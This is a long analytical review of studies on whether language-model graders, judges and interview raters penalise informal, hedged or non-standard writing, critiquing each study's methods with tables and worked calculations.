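| Original | "Overly direct" rewrite | "Completely indirect" rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| "yes you have the option to send out request the recipient" | "If you'd like, you have the option to request the recipient" | "One option you might consider is reaching out to the recipient" |
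| "correct" | "It seems the payment is finalized and unfortunately" | "It seems that refunds aren't available in this situation" |

The "overly direct" versions contain the softeners "If you'd like", "It seems" and "unfortunately". In the second row, the agent's original "correct" is much blunter than the version meant to be too direct. If a model treated these two rewrites alike, that would not show that it ignores directness, since both are indirect. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues checked that the rewrites kept their meaning, but do not describe checking that the style had changed in the intended direction.

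Some rewrites also fix errors in the transcript. The speech-recognition software had recorded one agent as saying "now i have the fourth access of the account". The informal version changed this to "Great, looks like I've got what I need from the account", which is casual but also far easier to understand. If a model scored the agent higher after that change, the better grammar could be the reason. Such fixes could also hide a real preference for formal speech, because the informal version could lose marks for its register and regain them for its clarity.

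The researchers' appendix includes a version of the call, labeled "Cleaned", with hesitations and filler words removed. Similar versions with more thorough repairs could serve as a control, because their flip rate would show how much tidying alone affects the verdicts. The results tables do not include that rate.

Repairs can change the meaning too. In another of the agent's turns, the software had written the stray words "the morning" after the agent said a refund was impossible. In the indirect rewrite, the company could not refund the payment "this morning", which suggests that it might do so later. A model asked whether the agent had resolved the problem could reasonably take that into account.

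Comparing the formal rewrites with the informal ones, instead of with the originals, would remove much of the problem with tidying. It would not isolate register completely, because the formal rewrites also add deference, such as "May I kindly ask", and the informal ones add warmth, such as "Hey there!".

### When the scorecard asks about tone

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues treat style as irrelevant to what each question measures, but several of their questions are about style. The clearest example is the question of whether the agent matched the customer's tone, whose instructions list speech that felt "robotic, scripted, or overly formal" as a fault. A model that changes its verdict from "yes" to "no" when the agent becomes overly formal is following those instructions, but they count the change as unfairness in their audit.

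Other questions are less clear-cut. The active-listening question is whether the agent explicitly showed readiness to help, and "I can help you with that" is more explicit than "Let me see what I can do for you". The instructions for judging the customer's experience list courteous language as a supporting sign but give more weight to how the customer responded. The question about personal details leaves no room for style, since it only covers whether the agent read them out first.

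The researchers classed four of the six questions as subjective and two as objective, so they could have reported the groups separately. A flip rate of 7 percent would be worrying on the question about personal details but might reflect correct scoring on the question about tone, and an average over all six questions doesn't distinguish the two cases. In a prompt meant to make the models fairer, the researchers told them not to penalise formality, but the tone question requires them to do so.

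In *Observe.AI at ACL 2026* (2026), a post on the company's website, co-founder Jithendra Vepa writes that scoring often reflects judgements specific to an organisation, such as whether an agent showed ownership of a problem. One company may want its agents to sound relaxed and another may not care, so a flip rate that combines questions reflecting both attitudes is of limited use to either company.

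The audit also leaves out how customers react to an agent's style. The style rewrites change the agent's words but not the customer's replies, so a customer who thanked a polite agent still thanks a curt one. In a real call, a customer who disliked the agent's manner might have complained. Keeping the replies fixed is sensible in a test of the model, because only the agent's style varies. But when a model has to judge the customer's experience, the unchanged replies are strong evidence that the call went well, and they may keep the verdict from changing.

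### The researchers' interest, and other audits

The researchers work for Observe.AI, which would benefit from a finding that models ignore style, because worried customers could then trust the scores. The company could also benefit from evidence of unfairness if it offered a way to detect unfairness. There is little sign that commercial interest shaped the result on style. The audit found problems with all 18 models, and Vepa's summary for the company gives the overall flip rates without mentioning the style result.

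A bigger obstacle is that outsiders can't check the work on real calls, because the 3,000 transcripts belong to the company and will understandably stay private. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, who published the audit at a leading language technology conference in July 2026, promised to release the synthetic calls, where formality seemed to matter most. Other researchers could then inspect the rewrites, analyze each question separately and count how many verdicts moved in each direction.

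Few other audits of workplace scoring vary directness or formality. Kharchenko and colleagues vary hedging, but in job interviews. *Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) compares models' scores for real interviews with Indian and British applicants, and relates the scores to features such as sentence length and readability. Its transcripts are closer to ordinary speech than most rewrites are. But applicants who speak in longer sentences may also give fuller answers, so a link between sentence length and scores cannot show how a model would have scored the same answer in a different style.

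## Do models give informal writing lower marks?

In one direct test, two models gave informal essays much lower marks but barely changed their marks for informal answers in mathematics and programming. The researchers recorded whether each change of style raised or lowered the mark, which the call-centre audit does not report. But the experiment was small, both models date from 2024, and the informal essays may have lost other qualities along with their formality. Studies of newer models have found smaller effects or none, though they mostly examined related features, such as simple vocabulary, rather than informality itself.

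### Sixty answers in four versions

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, put together 20 mathematics questions, 20 programming tasks and 20 prompts for argumentative essays on social topics. They wrote a good answer to each in standard academic English, then made three altered versions: one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with the phrasing of a non-native speaker.

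One of the mathematics answers solves a simple equation. The informal version begins "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides so 2x = 8", continues with dividing by 2, and ends "and boom x = 4". The non-native version includes "2x is becoming 8". Both versions are mathematically complete and correct.

Two models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, then graded all 240 answers in whole numbers from 1 to 10. Their instructions were to ignore writing style. The table gives the average number of points the essays lost and Cohen's d, a measure of effect size.

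| Version of the essay | Llama: points lost | Llama: d | Qwen: points lost | Qwen: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 4.25 | 1.20 | 2.29 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 2.92 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 1.19 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

All six losses on essays were statistically significant. The only other significant loss was 0.40 points, when Qwen graded mathematics answers with non-native phrasing. Llama took an average of 0.35 points off informal mathematics answers, but the losses varied so much that chance could easily explain the average. The paper's overall averages imply that informal wording lowered marks by no more than 0.2 points in programming with either model, or in mathematics with Qwen.

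### What a Cohen's d of 4.25 means

Cohen's d is an average difference divided by a standard deviation. Llama's informal essays lost 1.90 points on average, and the standard deviation of the 20 losses was about 0.45, so d is 4.25. Because the grades are whole numbers, either 16 essays lost two points, three lost one and one lost three, or 19 essays lost two points and one lost nothing. In both cases, Llama took a nearly fixed amount off each essay.

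When d is calculated this way, it rises as the losses become more alike, whatever their size. If every essay had lost exactly one point, the standard deviation would have been zero and d would have been infinite. Qwen took fewer points off for non-native phrasing than for informal language, but d is higher for non-native phrasing because 18 of those 20 essays lost exactly one point and the other two lost nothing.

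Jadhav and colleagues call a d of 4.25 rare in behavioural research and compare it with the usual threshold of 0.8 for a large effect. That threshold is meant for a d that divides by the spread of people's scores, but theirs divides by the spread of the marks lost. If the essays' original marks had a standard deviation of one point, the more usual calculation would give 1.9, which is still large but not extraordinary. People also vary from one occasion to the next, whereas the researchers ran both models at settings that remove almost all randomness.

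The loss in points is easier to interpret. With 20 essays, the 95 percent confidence interval for Llama's average loss is about 1.7 to 2.1 points, so the small sample is not a serious problem for this result. It is a bigger problem for mathematics and programming, where 20 answers are too few to rule out a small penalty.

### What else the informal essays may have lost

The informal versions mix casual words like "gotta" and "boom" with the texting spelling "u", which many teachers would count as an error. Errors probably don't account for most of the penalty, since the versions written to contain them lost only 0.60 and 0.30 points. This comparison also makes it unlikely that the models were just reacting to any edited text.

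A change in content is harder to rule out. The paper prints rewritten answers only for mathematics, where slang doesn't alter the equations. In an essay, changing the wording can change the argument. For example, rewriting "Social media can harm teenagers' sleep" as "phones totally wreck kids' sleep" makes the claim broader and less careful, so a grader who cared only about the argument could reasonably prefer the original. Jadhav and colleagues intended to keep the content the same, but they don't describe asking independent readers to check that they had.

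*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) altered students' answers in several ways before a model graded them. Paraphrasing barely affected the model's grading performance, while replacing words with synonyms reduced it the most, more than typing errors did. Some synonyms changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so the model had some reason to mark those answers wrong. The study tested noise in the wording, not informality, but it may be relevant because rewriting an essay in slang also replaces many words.

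The same small team wrote the original answers and decided what informal writing looks like. If all 20 informal essays used the same heavy slang, their nearly equal point losses are less surprising. The confidence interval accounts for variation in essay topics but not in what counts as informal. An essay with a few contractions and a chatty opening might lose nothing. Rewriting polished academic prose is also more likely to make an essay worse than better. A useful check would be to rewrite real students' casual essays in a formal style and see whether they gain two points.

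The contrast between subjects has more than one possible explanation. Jadhav and colleagues call it a "subjectivity gradient" and argue that models rely on style when a task calls for judgement. But all the original answers were good, with ratings from the team between 7 and 10, and a grader has little reason to consider the wording once it sees the right value of x. Informal wording might lower the mark more in an answer that earns only partial credit, where the grader has to decide how much the student understood.

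Finally, both models are old by late 2026. The experiment shows that capable models can mark informal essays down, but the 1.90-point deduction comes from one 2024 model and one set of rewrites.

### Newer models and real students' answers

In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were current in March 2026. The models marked 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had already marked for the students' degrees. For 608 of the assignments, the researchers related the marks to 33 features of the writing, including contractions, pronouns, sentence length and spelling errors.

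Many of these features rise and fall together, so the researchers combined them into six components. Two of these describe register. One contrasts conversational with formal style, and the other captures informal style. Neither reliably predicted the average of the three models' marks or the human marks. For a typical difference in either component (one standard deviation), the confidence intervals rule out a change of more than about 0.6 marks out of 100 in the models' average.

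GPT-5.4 was a partial exception, because its marks varied with the conversational-versus-formal component, though only by about half a mark per standard deviation. The human marks varied in the opposite direction, but this effect was just short of statistical significance.

These results don't contradict the grading experiment. Students rarely write "u gotta" in work they submit for a degree, so the assignments cover a much narrower range of styles than the rewritten essays do. The study is also correlational, and although the analysis accounts for length and vocabulary, it can't isolate the effect of register as well as a good rewrite can. All three models also bunched their marks towards the middle. When staff marked two assignments ten marks apart, the models marked them only about three apart, and a penalty for style might shrink in the same way.

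Casual writers could still lose marks indirectly. The models' marks correlated with 20 of the 33 features, while the human marks correlated with five. In particular, sentence complexity and readability helped to predict the marks of all three models but had no relation to the human marks. People who write casually often use shorter, simpler sentences, so a model that rewards complex ones could give them lower marks even if slang has no effect on its marking.

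An experiment on a different kind of test suggests that this effect can be small. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, studied a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 series that scores short answers about workplace and classroom dilemmas from 1 to 5. The system's designers wanted it to ignore writing quality. The researchers had a language model rewrite 545 real answers to make them easier or harder to read. They measured difficulty with a formula that uses word and sentence length to estimate the American school grade needed to understand a text.

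| Average reading grade | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 42 | 2.89 |
| 4.7 | 47 | 3.00 |
| 7.6 | 48 | 3.10 |
| 10.5 (original answers) | 54 | 3.11 |
| 13.2 | 49 | 3.22 |

Walsh and Ivan conclude that vocabulary and sentence structure have little effect, because versions up to about six grades apart received almost the same scores. But over the full ten grades, the average score rises by 0.33 points, which could matter to someone near a pass mark. Some of that rise may be due to content, since the simplest versions were also the shortest and may have left out a few details.

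The simplest answers scored 0.22 points lower than the originals, a loss of about 5 percent of the possible score range. Llama's penalty for informal essays was 21 percent of the range. The two studies' d values are not comparable, because Walsh and Ivan calculated theirs, 0.19, by dividing the 0.22-point loss by the spread of the scores.

The experiment tested simple language and spelling errors separately, but it didn't test informal language, which is different from simple language. One of the rewritten answers contains the sentence "First they can make a simple plan with dates", which a child could read but contains no slang. Random spelling errors hardly affected the scores until they reached about a third of all characters.

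The design of the scoring system may partly explain its resistance to style. The model only identifies particular features of an answer, such as a suggestion for resolving a conflict, and a statistical formula trained on human ratings turns these features into a score. Llama and Qwen, by contrast, had to give each whole essay a single score, which leaves more room for a general impression. But the two studies also differ in their models, texts and rewrites, so this explanation needs to be tested separately. Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the assessment, and they acknowledge that other scoring systems might behave differently.

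### Model judges and reward models

Developers also use language models to judge other models' answers. Studies of these judges often report a "style bias", but the bias seldom concerns informality.

The tone experiment in *Inside the Unfair Judge* comes closest to testing this. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to 4,500 questions twice, once to sound more scholarly and once to sound more emotional. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, gave the originals an average of 5.84 out of 10, the scholarly versions 6.01 and the emotional ones 5.77. Graduate students who compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals rated them as equal in quality. The gap of 0.24 points between the two kinds of rewrite is much smaller than the penalties in the grading experiment.

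These rewrites change both register and emotion. In one example, the scholarly version describes moss and trees as "taxonomically associated" with a forest, while the emotional version refers to "wretched, damp moss". The emotional version is melodramatic rather than casual, so its lower score is little evidence of how models would score someone who writes "gonna".

Scholarly wording raised scores by only 0.02 points on school mathematics problems and 0.07 on common-sense questions, but by 0.32 on graduate-level science questions. The science questions have definite answers, so subjectivity can't explain the larger gain. A small model may judge by style when it can't tell whether an answer is right. If so, stronger models should react less to style on factual questions, though they might still react to it in essays, which have no correct answer to check.

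Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested how judges respond to unnecessary technical terms, such as "hemodynamic homeostasis" in place of healthy blood pressure in an answer about exercise. They compared the choices of four reward models with those of people on the same pairs of answers. On jargon, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time, and they chose the jargon more often than people did. Three chat models acting as judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, differed from people most on length and vagueness. A preference for jargon makes a preference for formal wording more plausible but doesn't demonstrate it, because jargon is only one kind of formal language and the plain versions weren't casual.

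*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses "style bias" to mean a preference for text with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain paragraphs with the same content. The term does not refer to register. In a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose the formatted version between 73 and 97 percent of the time, compared with an average of 57 percent for two human readers. A researcher who compares a casual chat message with a formatted formal answer could easily mistake this preference for a penalty on informality.

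### Would a human grader do the same?

How we interpret a model's penalty for informal writing depends on whether teachers impose it too. The grading experiment can't show whether they do, because Jadhav and colleagues gave each question a single human score and used it for every version of the answer, so nobody graded the informal essays as a teacher would.

Human graders mark register when a rubric includes it. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed a Korean study in which three people who had specialised in Korean language and literature scored essays on 16 criteria, including whether the register suited the genre. Essays by language models outscored those by students by 18.35 points out of 100, and spelling conventions and register together accounted for 8.19 of those points. The models' essays got full marks for register in 70 of 72 ratings.

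The study had only six student essays, and the raters helped write the rubric after learning which essays came from models, so the size of the gap may not hold elsewhere. The study does show how much of a total score can depend on convention when the rubric counts it. In the grading experiment, by contrast, the researchers told the models to judge only the content.

Models may penalize spelling and grammar errors less than people do. Walsh and Ivan cite earlier research in which trained human raters gave quite different scores to texts with and without spelling mistakes, whereas such mistakes barely affected the scores from their own system. In the psychology assignments, grammar and spelling errors were among the few features that reliably tracked the human marks. Replacing a teacher with a model therefore does not necessarily make marking more sensitive to style.

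In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) compared GPT and Llama models with human graders and found only weak agreement. The models scored short or underdeveloped essays higher than people did. If casual essays tend to be short, this leniency could offset part of a penalty for informal register, and a comparison of average marks would not reveal either effect.

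Separate marks for content and language would make a penalty for informal writing easier to see. The Technical University of Munich's *AI as Essay Grader* describes a study in which 37 teachers and several models, now old, rated 20 essays by German students on ten criteria. Some criteria covered language, such as spelling and expression, and others covered content, such as structure and the logic of the plot. Teachers and current models could rate formal and casual versions of the same essays in this way. A lower mark for the casual version's expression could be legitimate, but a lower mark for its logic would be a style penalty, because the argument is unchanged. The teachers' ratings would show whether people impose the same penalty.

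## Do models give hedged interview answers lower marks?

In simulated job interviews, seven models scored hedged answers an average of 0.67 points lower than confident ones on a scale from 1 to 5. Kharchenko and colleagues, who ran the test, conclude that models mistake a cautious style for a lack of competence, and that this may hurt women in particular. However, some of the confident answers contain more information, and women hedge only slightly more than men. In a study of real interviews, hedging had no clear relation to the scores.

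### One hundred questions, two answers each

The benchmark has 100 questions for software engineers, some technical and others about habits such as handling feedback. Each question comes with a hedged answer and a confident one. For each simulated interview, the researchers drew ten questions at random, and a model rated the answers in each style for "clarity, relevance, and depth". A rating of 3 meant the answer met the requirements. The model then reread the answers along with its ratings and reasons, and decided whether to advance the candidate, advance them with reservations or reject them. Each model completed 20 interviews in each style.

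| Model | Hedged answers | Confident answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.44 | 3.74 | 1.30 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.42 | 3.07 | 0.65 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 2.80 | 3.44 | 0.64 |
| Command R+ | 2.65 | 3.25 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.25 | 2.80 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4 | 2.86 | 3.39 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B | 2.83 | 3.24 | 0.41 |
| Average | 2.61 | 3.28 | 0.67 |

The paper's figure of 3.89 for Phi-4's confident answers is almost certainly a misprint for 3.39. Only the lower figure is consistent with the overall average and with the gap of 0.53 that the paper gives for Phi-4 elsewhere.

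The abstract reports that hedged answers received ratings 25.6 percent lower. The averages are 2.610 for hedged answers and 3.276 for confident ones, so hedged answers scored about 20 percent lower (0.666 / 3.276). The abstract's figure probably comes from dividing the gap by the hedged average, which gives 25.5 percent and measures how much higher the confident answers scored. Since the scale starts at 1, it may be clearer to say that the gap covers 17 percent of the possible range. For Llama 3.3 70B, it covers 33 percent. In the grading experiment by Jadhav and colleagues, the same model marked informal essays down by 21 percent of the range.

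Hedged interviews also ended more often in rejection or in an advance with reservations. Kharchenko and colleagues chart these decisions but give no percentages in the text. Their code also included a pass mark of 3.0, under which the average hedged interview would fail with all seven models and the average confident one would pass with six. The models' decisions are not separate evidence of a penalty, though, because each model saw its earlier ratings before it decided.

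### Differences in content

Some of the paired answers differ in content as well as style. The excerpts below come from three pairs the researchers print as examples.

| Question | Hedged answer | Confident answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explain Big-O notation | "mainly their worst-case time and space complexity" | "the worst-case time and space complexity of an algorithm" |
| Your greatest strength | "I think one of my strengths is problem-solving" | "My greatest strength is problem-solving" |
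| Balancing several projects | "I try to prioritize tasks based on urgency and impact" | "I use task management tools, set clear priorities" |

Big-O notation describes how an algorithm's running time or memory use grows with the size of its input. Programmers also use it for average cases, so the word "mainly" makes the hedged answer more accurate. In the pair about projects, only the confident candidate mentions tools, and only the hedged one explains how to set priorities. The rubric gives higher marks for good examples, so a model might prefer the confident answer because it mentions tools.

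The paper also gives two accounts of where the answers came from. One passage calls both versions "human-generated", but according to another, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite a good baseline answer in the target style and then checked the result by hand. If only the hedged answers went through GPT-4o, they could have lost details that the confident ones kept. A neutral paraphrase would have helped rule this out.

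Kharchenko and colleagues argue that the hedged and confident answers were similarly detailed, since the models complained about missing detail in both. Six of the models did so in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones. But an interview counted the same whether the model found one vague answer or ten, and most interviews in both styles were counted, so the comparison could hardly reveal a difference in detail.

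The models' explanations are better evidence that hedging affected their judgement of competence. Llama 3.3 70B praised the clarity of eight of the 11 confident interviews and none of the 11 hedged ones. It also said that five of the confident candidates clearly understood the technical material, but said this of none of the hedged candidates. Differences as small as those in the printed pairs would not justify such different assessments. A recruiter who read these explanations would probably conclude that the hedged candidates knew less.

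Part of the penalty may still be legitimate, because one of the benchmark's ten categories is verbal communication. An employer who wants engineers to explain things firmly could reasonably give hedged answers lower marks in that category, but not in educational background. Separate results for each category would show how much of the gap comes from categories where style is irrelevant to what is being measured.

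In a parallel test, the researchers used answers without articles such as "the", as some learners of English write. Four of the seven models rated these answers significantly differently from the standard ones. The paper gives only p-values for this test, so readers can't compare the size of any penalty with the one for hedging. OLMoE and DeepSeek R1 marked hedged answers down but showed no clear reaction to missing articles, which suggests that they were not simply reacting to any departure from polished English.

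### From hedging to gender

Kharchenko and colleagues treat hedging as a marker of gender and warn that employers who use biased models may face legal liability. But in the job interviews they cite, from a thesis by Olof Arnell (2020), women used only 1.78 more hedges per thousand words than men, or about one extra hedge in every four 150-word answers.

The benchmark, by contrast, compares frequent hedging with none. The full text of the three hedged answers in the table above has 50 words and three hedges, or 60 hedges per thousand words. That is nearly three times the women's rate of 22.1 in Arnell's interviews. If these answers are typical and each hedge lowers the score by the same amount, 60 hedges per thousand words lower it by 0.67 points, and the difference between women and men accounts for 0.67 × 1.78 / 60, or 0.02 points. If a single hedge triggers the whole deduction, the gap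 would probably be smaller still, since most people of either sex would hedge at least once in 150 words.

The women and men in Arnell's study differed more in their use of hedging verbs (such as "think") than in their total use of hedges. The women used 10.95 hedging verbs per thousand words and the men 6.96, while the men used slightly more hedging adverbs and modal verbs. A model that penalised "I think" but ignored "probably" and "might" would therefore disadvantage women more than the totals suggest, but on the same assumptions the gap in marks would still be only about 0.04 points.

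In *Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren't They?*, Leaper and Robnett (2011) combined 29 studies of 3,502 people to test the linguist Robin Lakoff's proposal that women speak more tentatively than men because of their subordinate position in society. Women used slightly more tentative language overall (d = 0.23), and the difference was smaller for hedges alone (d = 0.15). If hedging follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would hedge more than a randomly chosen man about 54 times in 100. Outside research laboratories, the overall difference fell to 0.09 and was not statistically significant.

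Lakoff's explanation implies that the gender difference in tentative language should be larger when women and men talk to each other, but Leaper and Robnett found no significant increase. They think women's tentative language reflects sensitivity to the listener more than a lack of assertiveness. If they are right, a model that treats hedges as a lack of confidence would misjudge many of the women who use them.

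The setting may matter more than the average gender gap in hedging. *Gendered verbal behaviour in gatekeeping encounters*, a Stockholm student thesis on 40 job interviews, reports no significant gender difference in most of the five features it examined, including hedges. UC Davis' *Women Are Sort of More Tentative Than Men, Aren't They?* describes experiments by the communication researcher Nicholas Palomares, who found no gender difference in emails about neutral topics such as restaurants. He concluded that people become more tentative when a topic seems to belong to the other gender. Software could be such a topic for some women, so the gap might be wider in software interviews than in ordinary conversation. Researchers would have to count hedges in real software interviews to find out.

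### Real interviews with Indian and British applicants

For *Invisible Filters*, Rao and colleagues recorded 100 students at an Indian university and 100 people living in Britain or Ireland whose first language was English. Each answered five general interview questions on video, without an interviewer. Speech-recognition software transcribed the answers, and the researchers replaced names and places with placeholders. Technical problems reduced the sample to 99 transcripts from the first group and 95 from the second. The researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5, both now old, act as recruiters and rate each transcript from 1 to 5 for hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling.

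Median scores ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the British ones. Both models scored the Indian transcripts significantly lower on every measure except self-promotion, where only GPT-4o did.

The researchers then used regression to estimate how the score varies with one feature while the others stay fixed. These are the results for hireability.

| Feature | Change in score | Statistically significant? |
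|---|---|---|
| British rather than Indian transcript | +0.444 | Yes |
| One more word per sentence | −0.014 | Yes |
| One more point of reading ease | −0.016 | Yes |
| Higher share of different words | −0.656 | No |
| Higher share of hedges | +0.127 | No |
| Higher share of assertive words | +0.196 | No |

Hedging did not predict lower scores, and its estimated association with scores was slightly positive. This suggests that hedging at ordinary rates was not a major reason for the low scores. It doesn't refute the benchmark, because applicants who hedge more may also give more thoughtful answers, which would hide a penalty.

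Rao and colleagues interpret the result for sentence length as a possible penalty for long sentences, but this penalty nearly disappears once their formula for reading ease is taken into account. Each extra word per sentence directly lowers the predicted score by 0.014, but it also lowers reading ease by 1.015 points, and each point lost raises the score by 0.016. The two effects nearly cancel out. An extra 0.1 syllables per word, however, lowers reading ease by 8.46 points and so raises the predicted score by about 0.14. The models therefore gave higher scores to answers with longer words, a common sign of formal register, although such answers may also have had more substance.

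These features don't explain the gap between the countries, since British transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher after the researchers controlled for them. Cultural style could be a cause, but so could work experience. The Indian applicants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the British group were 30 or older and may have had more work to talk about. The gap was widest for storytelling, at 0.83 points after the same controls, which fits the work experience explanation. Speech-recognition errors may also have made some Indian answers look less fluent.

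Names are a less likely cause. The researchers put Indian names that suggested different genders, regions and castes into 50 of the Indian transcripts and found no robust effect on GPT-4o's scores, but they didn't compare Indian names with British ones.

Without human ratings of the same interviews, nobody can tell whether recruiters' marks would show the same gap. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) compares model and human ratings of the same writing by learners of Japanese. Six models and native Japanese raters all marked the learners down, most heavily on fluency, although nothing identified the writers as foreign. A model's ratings can therefore match people's and still put non-native writers at a disadvantage.

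### How model judges treat expressions of doubt

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, tested judges on an easier task than marking interviews. Each judge was given a factual question, a reference answer and a response, and decided whether the response was correct. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to some responses and phrases such as "I am confident that" to others. The table shows how often five judges accepted correct responses by GPT-4.

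| Judge | Plain response | With doubt added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |

Here the judge is given the right answer, so the writer's doubt is irrelevant. Three people who judged 100 plain responses were right 87.3 percent of the time, and three others who judged versions expressing doubt were right 87.0 percent. The sample is small, but it makes it unlikely that people's accuracy falls as much as GPT-4o's did.

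Expressions of doubt also raised GPT-4o's accuracy at rejecting wrong responses from 82.1 to 88.6 percent, because they made it more likely to mark any response as wrong. The judges did not reward confident phrases, and most slightly preferred responses without them.

The effect can change which of two models wins a comparison. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, responses from a stronger model beat those from a weaker one 58.6 percent of the time. When Lee and colleagues added expressions of doubt to the stronger model's responses, its win rate fell to 22.8 percent.

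Expressions of doubt barely affected Llama 3 70B's judgments when it had a reference answer, but strongly affected them when it had to choose between two responses. In the hiring benchmark, which provides no reference answers, the 70B Llama model also penalised hedging more than the 8B model did. Giving the model a reference answer might therefore reduce the penalty in technical interviews, but it would help less with questions that have no single correct answer, such as one about a candidate's greatest strength.

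All these judges are old, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that biases linked to overconfidence persist in five more recent reward models.

### When a hedge is evidence of weaker knowledge

Some hedges change what an answer claims. Kharchenko and colleagues treat "I know how to use Python and SQL" as equivalent to "I'm fairly comfortable using Python and SQL", and "I always take initiative" as equivalent to "I try to take initiative". Many employers would reasonably read the first version in each pair as a stronger claim.

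How much a hedge should count depends on what else the interviewer knows. Suppose half of all applicants understand a topic, and 30 percent of those who understand it hedge, compared with 60 percent of those who don't. An interviewer who knows only whether an applicant hedged should estimate a 33 percent chance that the applicant understands the topic if they hedged, and a 64 percent chance if they didn't.

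Now suppose the applicant also gives a full and correct explanation, which 90 percent of applicants who understand the topic can give, compared with 10 percent of those who don't. If hedging is otherwise unrelated to the quality of the explanation, the chance that the applicant understands is 82 percent with the hedge and 94 percent without it. The hedge still lowers the estimate, but by much less, because the explanation has already shown what the applicant knows. A large deduction for hedging is therefore harder to defend for an explanation of Big-O notation than for a claim about Python skills that the interviewer cannot check.

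Women and men may also hedge for different reasons. Dixon and Foster (1997), in *Gender and Hedging*, describe the linguist Janet Holmes's argument that women's hedges typically express warmth, and that men use hedges to convey imprecision more often than women do. If Holmes is right, a model that treats every hedge as doubt would misread women more often than men, even if both hedged equally often.

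Ignoring hedges altogether would also be a fault. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that a valid judge must change its verdict when, and only when, an edit alters the quality being assessed. They tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. The judges kept their verdicts after 94.5 percent of edits that changed only the surface of the text, but changed them after only 31.9 percent of edits that altered the quality being assessed. Chen and colleagues count removing a hedge as an edit of the latter kind, because "may improve" commits the writer to less than "improves". The judges were especially likely to miss such changes in commitment.

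A better interview test would apply both conditions, using three versions of each answer. For example, a candidate might be explaining why a database was slow. The plain version is "I checked the logs, and the index was missing." The polite version is "I checked the logs, and I think you'll find the index was missing." The doubtful version is "I didn't get to the logs, but the index might have been missing." A fair model should give the plain and polite versions the same score for technical knowledge and the doubtful one a lower score. People who don't know the purpose of the test should first confirm that the polite speaker sounds as well informed as the plain one. The test should also vary the number of hedges and include the rate real applicants use, about 20 per thousand words.

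Invented answers can't show how often real applicants hedge out of politeness. To find out, researchers could give applicants a written test of the same knowledge before the interview. If applicants who hedge a lot score 2 percent lower than other applicants on the written test but a model marks their interviews 20 percent lower, most of the deduction doesn't reflect a difference in knowledge.

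## Do people who write informally or indirectly get different help?

Models also react to the style of people who ask them for help. In one experiment, models wrote slightly plainer letters when the requests were hedged. In others, they gave different medical advice when the way patients described their symptoms changed. These users were not being scored, so it is harder to tell whether they were worse off. Most of the experiments also changed more than style. The clearest drops in accuracy come from tests of dialect and of long first-person stories.

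### The same letter, requested in two styles

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, tested whether the wording of a request affects the document a model writes. They took 427 requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Of these, 200 were for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two ways. One version added hedges, tag questions ("isn't it?"), collective reference ("our professor" for "my professor") and expressive adjectives such as "lovely", all of which earlier research associates with women. The other removed these features and was more assertive. Four models, all now old, then answered both versions.

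For example, one user wanted a cover letter for a tourist visa. The hedged version begins "Could you possibly help us out by drafting a cover letter", while the direct version begins "Write a cover letter".

The table gives averages for GPT-4's responses. The formality scores are F-measures from the main experiment. The other figures come from a repeat in which each request also included a name for the signature.

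| Measure | Emails, hedged request | Emails, direct request | Job applications, hedged request | Job applications, direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 60.2 | 63.1 | 66.0 | 67.7 |
| School grade needed to read it | 9.6 | 9.9 | 13.3 | 13.7 |
| Letters per word | 4.92 | 4.97 | 5.27 | 5.41 |
| Number of words | 201 | 212 | 284 | 284 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the word counts. The other three models also tended to give plainer answers to hedged requests, though not on every measure. Van Koevering and Field also describe the responses as shorter, but in the main experiment the number of words differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails. They call the effects of wording large and consistent. The effects are mostly consistent for emails and job applications, but the gap in reading difficulty is less than half a school grade.

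GPT-4's emails and letters were about equally polite whether the request was hedged or direct, even though the hedged requests contained between 7 and 60 times as many politeness markers. The emails and letters also scored about the same for confidence. The level of politeness seems to have depended on the kind of document requested rather than on how the user phrased the request.

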